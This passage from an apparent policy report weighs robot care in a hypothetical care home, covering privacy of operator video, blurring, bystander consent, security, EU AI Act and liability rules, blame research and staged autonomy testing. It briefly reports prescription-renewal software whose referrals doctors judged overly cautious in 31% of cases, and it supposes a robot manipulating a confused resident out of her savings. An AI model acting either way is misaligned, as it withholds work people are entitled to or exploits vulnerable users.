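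A few residents will not understand the explanation, however it is given. Relatives can say how the resident used to feel about strangers hearing her business, and the home should take that seriously, but even if they agree to the robot, she still does not know that anyone is listening. Staff should watch for signs that she minds, such as whispering or covering herself, and stop using the robot if they see them. Using the same operator every time and not switching control during a visit also help. If the resident takes the robot for her late husband, Maria need not argue with her but should not speak as him or use the mistake to draw out information. When the talk turns to something the resident might want to keep private, Maria can stop asking questions and send for a carer the resident knows.

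## Protecting privacy when an operator can see and hear

A remote operator can stop asking questions when a resident starts talking about something private, but by then the robot may have recorded the conversation. Someone the resident has never met could later play it back, or an engineer could use it to train software. A care home therefore needs to know who sees and hears the resident during a visit and what happens to the images and speech afterwards.

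### Where images and speech go

A remotely operated robot has to send pictures, and usually sound, out of the room because the operator can't work without them. An autonomous robot can avoid sending them, but only if all its software runs on board and the supplier collects no recordings.

| | Remote operation | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees and hears the resident live? | The operator, and anyone near the operator's screen | Nobody, unless staff monitor the robot |
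| What leaves the building? | Live pictures and usually sound | Possibly nothing; pictures, sound or text if a distant server does some of the work |
| What might the supplier store? | Recordings and the operator's commands | Recordings and the software's actions |
| How could these help with training? | Software can learn to copy the operator | Engineers can find and correct the software's mistakes |
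| Who might retrieve them later? | Supervisors, engineers and contractors | The same people |

People other than the operator can see what Tau Robotics' cleaning robots record. The robots have cameras on the head and both wrists, and one operator watches the live video, according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. Supervisors and support staff can see the footage if a customer complains or something goes wrong, and so can engineers and the contractors who store and process it. Tau keeps the video indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion. The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) adds that the live video goes only to a station inside Tau's facility, but people can access saved video from elsewhere. Customers also give Tau a perpetual licence to the footage, and the licence continues after their accounts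 end.

Tau's customers cannot refuse the recording, because the company uses the video to train software that it hopes will replace the operator. If a customer later asks for deletion, Tau will stop using the video but says it cannot "un-train" a model already trained on it.

The recording also continues when the software takes over. According to Menow.fr's *Ces robots font le ménage chez de vrais clients*, Tau's policy describes continuous video of the visit, so a customer could be filmed even while the robot vacuums autonomously. The supplier has a commercial reason to keep such footage. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that robotics companies spend more than $100 million a year on real-world training data.

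Robot vacuum cleaners work without an operator, but company staff may still see what they record. Ecovacs' privacy policy allowed the manufacturer to collect photos, videos and voice recordings for research, and possibly to keep those that customers had deleted in the app, according to Schneier's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (2024). CHOICE's *What your robot vacuum knows about you* reports that, if a customer gives permission, employees of affiliates in China view images of objects that the software cannot recognise. Such images can be intimate. In the case covered by Kowatek's *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet*, screenshots ended up on Facebook.

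### A visiting carer, or a stranger with a camera

Supporters of remotely operated home robots argue that people already give up some privacy when they let in a housekeeper or plumber, BGR reports. The comparison is stronger in a care home, where residents are used to carers seeing them undressed. An operator who works for the home, has met the resident and answers to a manager may see less through the robot than she would in the room. The Robot Report, a trade publication, has suggested placing humanoids in eldercare facilities for workers to operate from miles away, though it acknowledges the privacy concerns.

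Critics can reply that a carer in the room has no recording to replay. The resident can also see where the carer is looking and ask her to turn round, but a robot with cameras on its wrists may be filming something its face isn't pointing at. If a robot spends five minutes each evening helping a resident undress, each camera records about 30 hours of video a year. Deleting everything after 24 hours would leave only five minutes per camera at any time.

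Both arguments can be right because they describe different arrangements. Maria's unrecorded visits are much like a carer's, unlike recorded visits by a different contractor each week. A visit in which Maria operates the robot but her employer keeps the video is harder to judge, because even if the resident trusts Maria completely, that gives her no reason to trust whoever watches the video later.

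Residents' preferences may also depend on these details. The older woman in the Swiss interviews who would rather have a robot bathe her objected to having a succession of different carers. A rota of remote operators would recreate that problem, but she might accept one operator she knew.

TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports a poll of the outlet's WhatsApp followers about 1X's humanoid NEO learning from data in their homes. Of the 870 respondents, 340 (39%) called it awful and a "total breach of privacy", 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, and 48 were happy with it. They chose to answer and were thinking about housework, so the poll is weak evidence about the views of frail people who need intimate help. The home should ask its own residents separately about a nurse they know watching live, a stranger watching live, and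 a recording that staff open only after an accident, because a single question about "cameras" would combine all three.

### What 1X and Tau promise

NEO's owner has to approve each operator session with a spoken command or a phone, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. This gives the owner real control in a private house. But a care home would own the robot its residents use, so a manager could approve a session for a resident who doesn't want it. The resident needs to be able to refuse, and agreeing to a session at breakfast should not count as approval for help with undressing at night.

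Both companies let customers restrict where the robot goes. Tau's robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in, and NEO's owner can mark similar rooms as off limits. SMARTmania points out that a robot barred from the bathroom cannot clean it. This is a bigger problem in a care home, because residents need some of their most sensitive help in the bathroom. Keeping a robot out of a room also doesn't necessarily stop its cameras from seeing inside. From the corridor, they could see through an open bedroom door, or see the bed in a mirror.

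Accounts differ on what NEO blurs. SMARTmania reports that 1X promises to blur people, while Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that the company promises to blur the faces of those who do not wish to appear. Blurring only a resident's face would do little to protect her dignity while she undresses. Even if the robot blurs the whole person, letters on the table remain readable, and Ken Goldberg told CBS News that Tau's cameras could capture receipts and bills.

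The home needs to know where the blurring happens. If software blurs the picture only in the operator's headset, the stored copy may still be clear. Blurring the video on the robot before sending it is safer, but the software still has to find the person in every frame. At 30 frames a second, five minutes of video contains 9,000 frames. Software that succeeded in 99% of them would leave 90 clear, and one clear frame is enough to humiliate someone. Tau does not blur its training footage and tells customers on its website that there is "no separate, sanitized copy".

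A light is a simpler protection. The rings at NEO's ears change colour when an operator connects, which BGR says shows the user that someone is watching and listening. A resident could reasonably assume she is in private when the rings are unlit, but the robot might still be recording for its software. The robot would need a separate sign for recording, and preferably a physical cover for the camera.

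Tau has disabled its robots' microphones, so the operator can talk to customers but not hear them. This protects private conversations during cleaning, but it would be dangerous during personal care because the operator would not hear the resident say "stop" or "I feel dizzy".

1X says that NEO works for customers who do not share their data, though its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has described sharing as part of a social contract with the first buyers. Under 1X's *Privacy Policy*, the company may disclose personal information to authorities or transfer it in a merger, sale or bankruptcy. The home should ask whether that information includes video from residents' rooms, and have the answer written into its contract.

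The evidence for most of these protections is the companies' own descriptions. As of July 2026, NEO was not expected to reach American homes until the end of the year, according to Chip.pl's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026), so independent testers had had little chance to examine it in ordinary use. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that a journalist tried Tau's service. The first visit ended early after the robot kept stalling, which Tau blamed on heat shutting down the operator's equipment. On the second visit, the robot cleaned more smoothly but left taps dripping.

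A trial of housework cannot show whether a company deletes every copy of a video. Before any resident uses a robot, staff at the home could put a sign with a code word in an off-limits room, send the robot past the open door, and ask the supplier for everything the robot recorded. They could also ask the supplier to delete a test video and have an independent auditor look for remaining copies, including any held by contractors.

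### Help with undressing

Suppose a resident in the hypothetical care home wants the robot to help her undress for bed. She sits on the edge of the bed while it draws her cardigan off her shoulders. Then she stands with one hand on its arm and lowers her trousers with the other. While she is seated, the most likely accident is a caught sleeve or a strained shoulder. Once she stands, she can trip on the trousers around her ankles.

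The robot has to sense where a person's arms and clothes are, but nobody else has to see them. Software on the robot could use the camera to find a sleeve and discard each image immediately. An operator, however, has to be able to perceive a danger to prevent an accident.

| What the operator receives | What it shows | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clear video | Face, grip, clothing and posture | Anything behind the robot's arms or out of view |
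| Depth data (the distance to each visible point) | Posture, leaning and bending knees | A pale face, a wet floor, or a hem under a foot |
| Video with the body blurred | The room and roughly where the resident is | Her grip, feet and clothing |
| Clear video below the knee | Feet, slippers, hem and floor | Her face, her grip and most leaning |
| Sound only | "I feel dizzy" | Any danger that makes no noise |

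Depth data hides skin colour and the letters beside the bed, but it still records the shape of an undressed body, possibly in some detail at close range. Tau logs depth data with its video, so a home should not assume a supplier treats depth data as harmless. Blurring creates a more direct conflict because a blur strong enough to hide the resident's body also hides the cloth around her feet.

A remote operator can't stop a fall once it begins, so she can do most to prevent one before the resident stands. She could therefore have a clear view while the resident is seated and fully dressed, to check the floor, the slippers and how steady the resident seems. When undressing starts, the robot could send only sound and the picture below the knee, and save neither. It would have to crop the picture before sending it, because cropping it only on the operator's screen would leave the full picture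 stored.

Operators may miss more hazards with this narrower view. Suppose 20 in every 10,000 stands involve a visible hazard, and operators notice 16 of them with clear video but 13 with the narrow view, so they miss three more. A resident who stands once each evening would take about 27 years to reach 10,000 stands, and with clear video an operator would see her undressed on every one of those evenings. Across all 40 residents, though, operators using the narrow view would miss between four and five extra hazards a year, some of which could end in a broken hip. These figures are invented, but the home could measure real ones with volunteers wearing loose clothes over swimwear.

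A resident who is steady on her feet might reasonably choose the narrow view, or no operator at all when the robot helps with her cardigan. For someone who often faints, a carer should be in the room. The carer will also see her undressed, but can hold her up and does so without creating any video. If a resident wants the robot so that nobody sees her, it could help while she is seated, with a carer waiting outside the door until she needs to stand.

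### People who never agreed

An operator may see and hear people other than the resident, such as a roommate, a visiting grandson, a carer or a confused neighbour who wanders in. None of them has agreed to this. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that people who encounter a company's robot may not know whether an operator or software controls it, or what choice they have. Privacy settings in an app are also of little use to these bystanders if they don't have the app.

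Tau lets anyone present stop a visit, which gives bystanders more power than a setting would. But stopping it can cost the customer the fee, so a guest may feel too awkward to object. Tau keeps faces unblurred but promises not to match them across visits, so a guest who objects later would probably have to say when and where the robot filmed them.

Blurring only people who object could require more surveillance, because the software would have to recognise them. It is simpler to blur everyone or record no one. In a shared room, a curtain can block the camera but not the microphone, which may pick up the roommate's phone call. The home could use the robot for intimate care only when the roommate is out or has agreed. If someone walks in unexpectedly, the robot should stop sending pictures, but it must keep supporting a resident who is already on her feet. Carers also need protection, since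 they may find it hard to refuse a camera their employer has brought in.

### Access by outsiders

Someone who hacked a robot could watch a resident live, copy stored video or move the robot. The Jerusalem Post reports that Børnich has acknowledged some risk of a security breach remains despite 1X's layers of protection. An autonomous humanoid with an internet connection could also be exposed. Fortune has reported that one man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums. A similar breach of humanoids could be worse, because they have arms and are tall enough to see much more than a vacuum can.

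Alexander Koch told CBS News that Tau has "full control" over its data because the cameras, networking and computers are its own. That may reduce the number of other companies involved, but it does not show that the system is secure, and it gives no protection against misuse by Tau's staff.

Roborock, which makes robot vacuums, describes some safeguards that a humanoid could copy. Its video calls are off by default. To enable them, the user has to change a setting in the app and press a button on the robot, which a remote intruder could not do. Each call also needs a password, and the video is encrypted between the robot and the app. But if a resident fell, an operator might need to connect when nobody was there to press the button, so the home would have to decide in advance whether to allow emergency access. Any such access should set off a loud signal in the room and alert staff in the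 building.

The home should also give each operator a separate account, keep a log of who watched what, and close accounts as soon as operators leave. The robot itself should enforce the limits on its force and speed, so that an intruder with an operator's password cannot remove them. Before buying, the home can ask for an independent security test of the exact model and software version. Deleting recordings early also reduces what an intruder could copy.

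## Legal duties and responsibility for harm

After an accident, however, a deleted recording may have been the best evidence of who or what was controlling the robot. This matters because some laws apply only to software that makes decisions, while others apply regardless of who or what is in control. Suppose the invented care home is in the European Union, where the main laws take effect in stages.

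| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI (AI Act, Article 50) |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children (AI Act, Article 5) |
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for national laws that implement the new Product Liability Directive |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act |
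| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the last two dates, which are later than the original ones. A home that buys a robot in December 2026 therefore cannot yet rely on the high-risk rules to protect its residents.

### When a robot counts as high-risk

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to robots based on what their software does and has no category for humanlike ones. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as decisions or speech, so a language model qualifies but a fixed script does not.

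Annex III lists uses that are high-risk in themselves, including inferring emotions from biometric data such as a face or voice. A robot that judges from a resident's voice that she is sad would normally be covered. Word lists like those of the android ERICA would not, because a person's choice of words is not biometric data. The Act's recitals also exclude physical states such as pain and tiredness, so software that looks only for signs of pain in a resident's face may not be covered, even though she might find it just as intrusive.

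AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Under the Omnibus text published by the Council of the EU (2026), a safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that keeps a robot upright while a resident holds its arms would be a safety component, unlike software that chooses her music.

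A humanoid is machinery, and the Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment when machine-learning software with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. People could dispute whether that phrase covers software that learned during development but no longer changes once the robot is on sale. A home should ask the supplier how it interpreted the phrase, and why.

| Robot | High-risk? | Main rules |
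|---|---|---|
| Converses, without inferring emotions from face or voice | Usually not | Article 50, since August 2026 |
| Infers emotions from face or voice | Normally yes | AI Act directly, from 2 December 2027 |
| Helps people stand, with learned safety software that needs outside assessment | Yes | Machinery Regulation, with added AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Medical device with AI safety software that needs outside assessment | Yes | AI Act and medical-device law together, from 2 August 2028 |
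| Driven by a person, with no AI system on board | No | Machinery, data-protection and care law, and device law if it has a medical purpose |

The third row reflects a late and disputed change. The Omnibus removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for machinery and told the European Commission to write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation. In its statement *AI omnibus* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the end of double assessment and estimated that a typical small manufacturer would save up to €600,000 in the first year. The trade-union federation industriAll Europe objected that the strictest safeguards would no longer apply to machinery.

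Who is right depends largely on what the Commission writes. The Omnibus requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but the list of provisions to carry over covers the maker's duties and omits Article 26. That article requires an organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In a care home, this duty could therefore apply to software that reads a resident's mood but not to software that pulls her out of a chair.

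If a maker lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the AI Act's high-risk rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. Makers of household humanoids update their software often, so they may struggle to show that a design stayed the same.

### What the Act asks of oversight

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice abnormal behavior, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state. For a robot holding up a resident, a safe halt means more than cutting the power. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

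This is a better test than asking whether a human is "in the loop". An operator who watches ten robots and learns about a problem only after a fall does not have effective oversight, even with a stop button. The article does not set a maximum number of robots per operator or a reaction time, so the home still has to determine both by testing.

Article 4, as amended by the Omnibus, already requires organisations that use AI to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate it on their behalf, taking into account the people they use it on. This would include contract operators, though organisations do not have to guarantee that these operators reach a particular level of literacy.

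### What people must hear, and what is forbidden

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of AI that interacts directly with people to ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The information must be clear and given no later than the first interaction. A single announcement might satisfy this wording but could still leave a resident with dementia confused a month later. According to the recitals, makers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, which is a reason to repeat the announcement.

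An organisation that uses emotion recognition must also inform the people exposed to it, including visitors. But Article 50 doesn't require anyone to reveal a human operator. A nurse who speaks through the robot while residents think they are talking to software doesn't breach the duty to disclose AI. The home would probably breach data-protection law, however, by not telling residents who receives their images and speech.

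Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A resident's bedroom is also a carer's workplace, so software that can lawfully infer whether the resident is frightened may be illegal if it also infers whether the carer is irritable.

The article also bans AI that uses manipulative techniques, or exploits weaknesses due to age or disability, to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. This ban could cover a robot that keeps telling a confused resident it is lonely until she gives away her savings, but it would not cover repeated reminders to drink more water.

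The bans that begin on 2 December 2026 apply to AI that generates or alters intimate images, so they do not cover a robot that only films a resident undressing. They also do not cover software that blurs her body, because the Omnibus excludes alterations that do not increase exposure.

### When a person does all the driving

A robot that a person controls entirely may contain no AI system in the legal sense. A clear example would be a wheeled robot with hand-written motor software and a nurse's live voice. This exemption covers fewer two-legged robots, because the operator cannot balance them by hand. If the balancing software was developed with machine learning, the robot contains AI even though a person chooses every word and gesture.

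The AI Act requires competent overseers for high-risk AI systems but sets no requirements for a person who remotely operates a robot without AI. Other laws have to govern that person's conduct.

The Machinery Regulation applies because the robot has powered moving parts, regardless of who or what controls them. Under the regulation, a lost wireless connection must not create a hazard. Autonomous mobile machines must also have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely see what the machine is doing and stop it or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not run while that function is off. A home that buys such a robot should therefore ask what the robot does when the supervisor logs out.

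Whether medical-device law covers a robot depends on the purpose its maker gives it. A maker that sells a robot to treat disease or compensate for a disability cannot avoid the law by having a person operate it. Calling the same hardware a "companion" may mean the law does not apply, but the maker's advertising counts as evidence of the robot's purpose.

The General Data Protection Regulation applies whether the robot is remotely operated or autonomous. The home needs a legal basis for using residents' images and health information, and probably must formally assess the risks before it starts. If an operator in another country views the video, that can count as a transfer of data abroad even if the recording stays on a European server. A supplier that also trains software on the footage needs its own justification.

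A nurse generally keeps her professional duties when she works through a robot. Because the law on professional care is mostly national, a care home should ask the regulator whether a contractor abroad may legally give the same help.

### China and the United States

China's rules on humanlike AI interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, define their scope by emotional interaction rather than by type of machine. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 covered public AI services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with people through text, images, sound or video. It had no separate category for robots. Under that wording, the rules would cover a talking companion robot if software chose its words, but not a silent lifting robot or a nurse speaking through a robot. The draft also required a human to take over when a user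 spoke of suicide, which would oblige some autonomous services to keep operators available. A supplier would need to check both the scope and the takeover requirement against the final text.

The United States has no general federal statute on AI in robots. The Food and Drug Administration regulates robots that are medical devices, and state law governs most injury claims. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of "companion chatbots" to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law exempts simple voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship with the user, but this exemption probably wouldn't cover a robot that remembers a resident's grandchildren and asks about them every morning.

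Another California law, AB 316, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm or that someone else was partly at fault.

### Two seconds to prevent a fall

Suppose software is moving the robot as it helps a resident stand, and the nurse Maria is watching remotely. The resident's knee gives way, and after two seconds nothing Maria does can prevent the fall. If network delays use up 0.3 seconds, she has 1.7 seconds to notice, understand and choose. She also has to choose well, since a plain "stop" might freeze the robot's arms when the resident needs them to follow her down. (All the figures in this case are invented.)

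| Party | Possible duty | Evidence that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Design the robot to support or lower a resident by itself, and warn about people it cannot safely help | Force and balance logs, test results, earlier accidents |
| Care home | Choose a suitable robot, assess the resident, follow the instructions, and have a carer near enough to help | Her care plan, staffing records, the home's own trials |
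| Operator and her employer | Watch with reasonable care and act on warnings; the employer must provide training and a manageable workload | Who had control at each moment, what Maria's screen showed, how many robots she was watching |
| Network provider | Deliver the service it promised in its contract | Connection logs and the contract's limits on liability |

The resident would most likely bring a claim about the robot itself against its manufacturer. The new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and holds manufacturers liable for defects without proof that they were careless. The resident must still show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so an older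 robot would fall under the previous rules.

A robot can be defective without malfunctioning. If the maker assumed in its safety case that an operator would catch a falling resident within two seconds, but operators rarely could in tests, the design itself may lack the safety people are entitled to expect. Under the directive, the maker also cannot reduce what it owes the resident by showing that Maria made a mistake. If the resident's loss is €60,000 and a court later finds the home 30% responsible, the resident could collect the whole sum from the maker, which could then try to recover €18,000 from the home.

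Claims against the home and Maria usually require proof of fault under national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025. If Maria is the home's employee, the home will generally have to pay for her mistakes at work.

Suppose Maria was reading a message when the knee gave way. That was careless, but if even attentive operators prevent only one such fall in ten, the resident would probably have fallen anyway. Many courts would then find that Maria's lapse did not cause the injury, though some legal systems compensate people for the lost chance of avoiding the injury. The home may be in a worse legal position than Maria, because if it knew the one-in-ten figure and still treated her as the main safeguard, its decision to leave the resident without a carer nearby could well have caused the fall.

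The answer changes if the resident said "I feel dizzy" 30 seconds earlier, because Maria then had half a minute to keep her in the chair rather than two seconds to catch her. A court should look at the whole visit, so the home needs a synchronised record of warnings, commands and changes of control. It can keep this record routinely and save video only after an accident.

If a dropped connection caused the harm, the resident would still have difficulty suing the network provider, whose contract is with someone else and probably caps its liability. Under the directive's recitals, makers are not responsible for failures of internet access as such, but a product can be defective if it does not stay safe when it loses its connection. The resident may therefore have a claim against the maker.

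### How autonomy shifts blame

Legal liability and ordinary blame can differ, and blame affects who loses a job or gets an apology. In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. When the robot was more autonomous, people gave it more credit and blame, and gave less to themselves and the other participants. Explanations reduced the blame people put on one another but not on the robot. If this applies to operators, Maria might feel less responsible for a robot that mostly runs itself, even though the home relies on her to notice its rare failures.

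Furlough, Stokes and Gillan had 164 people read about failures by human-robot teams and divide the blame. According to the study's abstract, humans received the most blame overall. Autonomous robots received almost as much, while non-autonomous robots received almost as little as environmental factors. NC State's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?* goes further, reporting that people usually blamed the robot if they were told it was autonomous.

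People can blame a robot more without blaming the responsible human less. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, asked 145 people about workplace and other accidents, varying only whether the text called the device an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". The robot label raised blame for the device by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, but blame for the manager responsible for safety hardly changed (0.03 points). These results may differ from Kim and Hinds' because this manager had an explicit duty, whereas Kim and Hinds' participants were judging themselves and one another. If so, giving a person a clear duty in advance could stop blame from shifting to the machine.

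When a robot's operator is hidden, people may not hold the operator responsible at all. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which a humanlike robot called Robovie miscounted the items participants had found in a scavenger hunt and denied them a $20 prize. Participants did not know that a hidden person was controlling Robovie, so they could hardly blame that person. Afterwards, 65% said Robovie was at least partly to blame.

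Research on cars comes closer to Maria's case. An international team asked 5,000 people about fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared the driving. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports that respondents blamed whichever one wrongly took over from the other. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that they blamed the machine less when both made mistakes. If the robot pulls wrongly and Maria fails to stop it, onlookers may therefore blame her too much.

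People may blame a robot's operator even if they understand that it was hard for her to prevent the harm. TU Delft's *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes an experiment in which people mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

These studies mostly used written scenarios rather than real injuries, and none shows how a court would rule. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* also distinguishes moral blame from financial responsibility. A jury might think the robot caused the fall, feel angry with Maria, and order the maker to pay.

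### An accountable person, or a scapegoat

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this danger. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control. Maria is in this position if the home advertises that "a nurse supervises every movement" but gives her only 1.7 seconds.

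The reply is that victims need someone who can answer for what happened. A robot cannot apologise, lose a licence or explain itself to a victim's family. The philosophers Stuart and Kneer worry that blaming machines could reduce the accountability of the people who own, use and design them. If the home removed Maria because her position was unfair, the family might find the maker blaming the home and the home blaming the software.

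This is a good argument for naming someone, but not for naming Maria. Someone who could have prevented the fall should answer for it, such as the manager who decided how many robots each operator would watch and whether a carer had to be in the room. Maria should answer for what she could control, including ignoring a resident who said she was dizzy. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends designing oversight so that the overseer has both the knowledge and the causal influence that moral responsibility requires.

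The home can write this division into its procedures before an accident. It could give families the manager's name, let operators refuse an act they cannot supervise safely, and rule out disciplining them for missing an event shorter than operators' reaction time in tests. The home should refuse to sign a supplier's contract that makes the operator or the home pay for every fall that happens "under supervision".

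## Deciding when the robot may act without supervision

The home should decide separately for each act whether the robot may do it without supervision, and give the software more freedom only when it meets a standard that the home set beforehand. To avoid arguments over who pays for a fall that happens while the robot is supervised, a supplier could declare that its robot no longer needs supervision. The home should not accept this for the robot as a whole, because months of good conversation are no evidence that it can hold up a resident whose knee gives way.

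Utah is trying something similar with prescription renewals, which need no robot. In a pilot that began in January 2026, software from the company Doctronic handles renewal requests. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025, divides the pilot into three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors review each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review each one afterwards, and from then on they check 5% to 10% a month. The software can renew only drugs on a fixed list and cannot change a patient's treatment. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point.

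### Six steps for a medicine reminder

A care home could divide the release of medicine reminders into smaller steps. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Step | Who acts | What the home needs before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define failure | Nobody yet | A list of failures, graded by harm, that nurses agreed before seeing any results |
| 2. Simulate and stage | Software, with simulated residents and then actors | No serious failure in 300 staged reminders, many of them difficult |
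| 3. Compare silently | An operator, while the software records what it would have said | Nurses judge the software at least as safe as the operators over 300 reminders |
| 4. Require approval | Software, after an operator approves each sentence | No serious error in 1,000 reminders, counting proposals that operators rejected |
| 5. Allow interruption | Software, while an operator watches and can break in | No serious error in 3,000 reminders, counting errors that operators prevented |
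| 6. Release within limits | Software alone | Continuing checks of a random sample |

Doctronic's early results show why failure has to be defined first. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors thought the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. That figure is flattering because the second doctor saw only the cases the first had doubted, so the second review could only raise it.

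Utah has a similar pilot with Legion, a company whose software renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the software to agree with doctors more than 98% of the time over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Neither of Doctronic's figures would meet the lower threshold. But agreement is a crude measure, since nine disagreements in 1,000 could be nine requests for a blood test or nine dangerous combinations of drugs. Doctors also disagree among themselves. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with one another.

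The home should therefore set separate limits for minor failures, such as a wrong name, and serious ones, such as prompting a double dose or recording a dose that the resident has not taken. It should also limit needless calls for help, because a robot that fetched a nurse every time would never make a serious error but would save nobody any work. Doctors judged 31% of Doctronic's referrals to a doctor overly cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Utah's AI office called this caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

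The silent comparison in step 3 puts no resident at risk, but it can test only one sentence at a time. Once the operator says something different from what the software would have said, the resident answers the operator, so the home cannot find out how the conversation would have gone with the software.

Approval and interruption are much less useful when the robot helps someone stand, since a remote operator can rarely stop a fall. For that task, the home would have to rely more on step 2, carried out first with jointed dummies and then with volunteers in harnesses. In the later steps, a carer should stand within reach of the resident.

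The limits in step 6 should be specific enough for a carer to check. For example, the robot might be allowed to remind residents only about their morning tablets, in their own rooms, if they can say what the tablets are for and a nurse is on the same floor. Some events should always bring in a person. For example, Legion's software must refer a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks.

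### How much a run without failures proves

If a robot fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. It works for more than about 30 trials. If the robot fails once, the limit is the p for which the chance of no more than one failure is 5%:

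(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 4.7/n

| Trials | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure | Time needed at 20 conversations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 15 days |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.47% | 50 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 150 days |

A test that allows no failures can reject a good robot. A robot that fails in only 0.1% of trials has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300. A test that allows one failure in 475 trials supports the same 1% limit on the failure rate and would reject this robot only about 8% of the time.

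A supplier that keeps submitting new versions may eventually pass the test by chance. If ten versions each fail in 1% of trials, the chance that at least one gets through 300 trials without a failure is about 40%. The home should ask how many versions failed before one passed, and retest that version with new cases.

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) point out in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that people have misread the upper limit, taking three as a reasonable maximum for the number of future failures. A robot with a true failure rate of 1% would have about a 35% chance of failing more than three times in its next 300 trials.

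Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the upper limit on the error rate as a cautious estimate can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose the robot has made no serious error in 300 reminders and the night staff are known to make one in 0.5% of theirs. If the home treated the robot's 1% limit as its actual error rate, it would reject a robot that could well be safer than the staff. Winkler, Smith and Fryback would instead combine the trial results with what is already known, such as results from other homes. This makes better use of the evidence, but the home should be wary if the prior knowledge comes from the robot's supplier.

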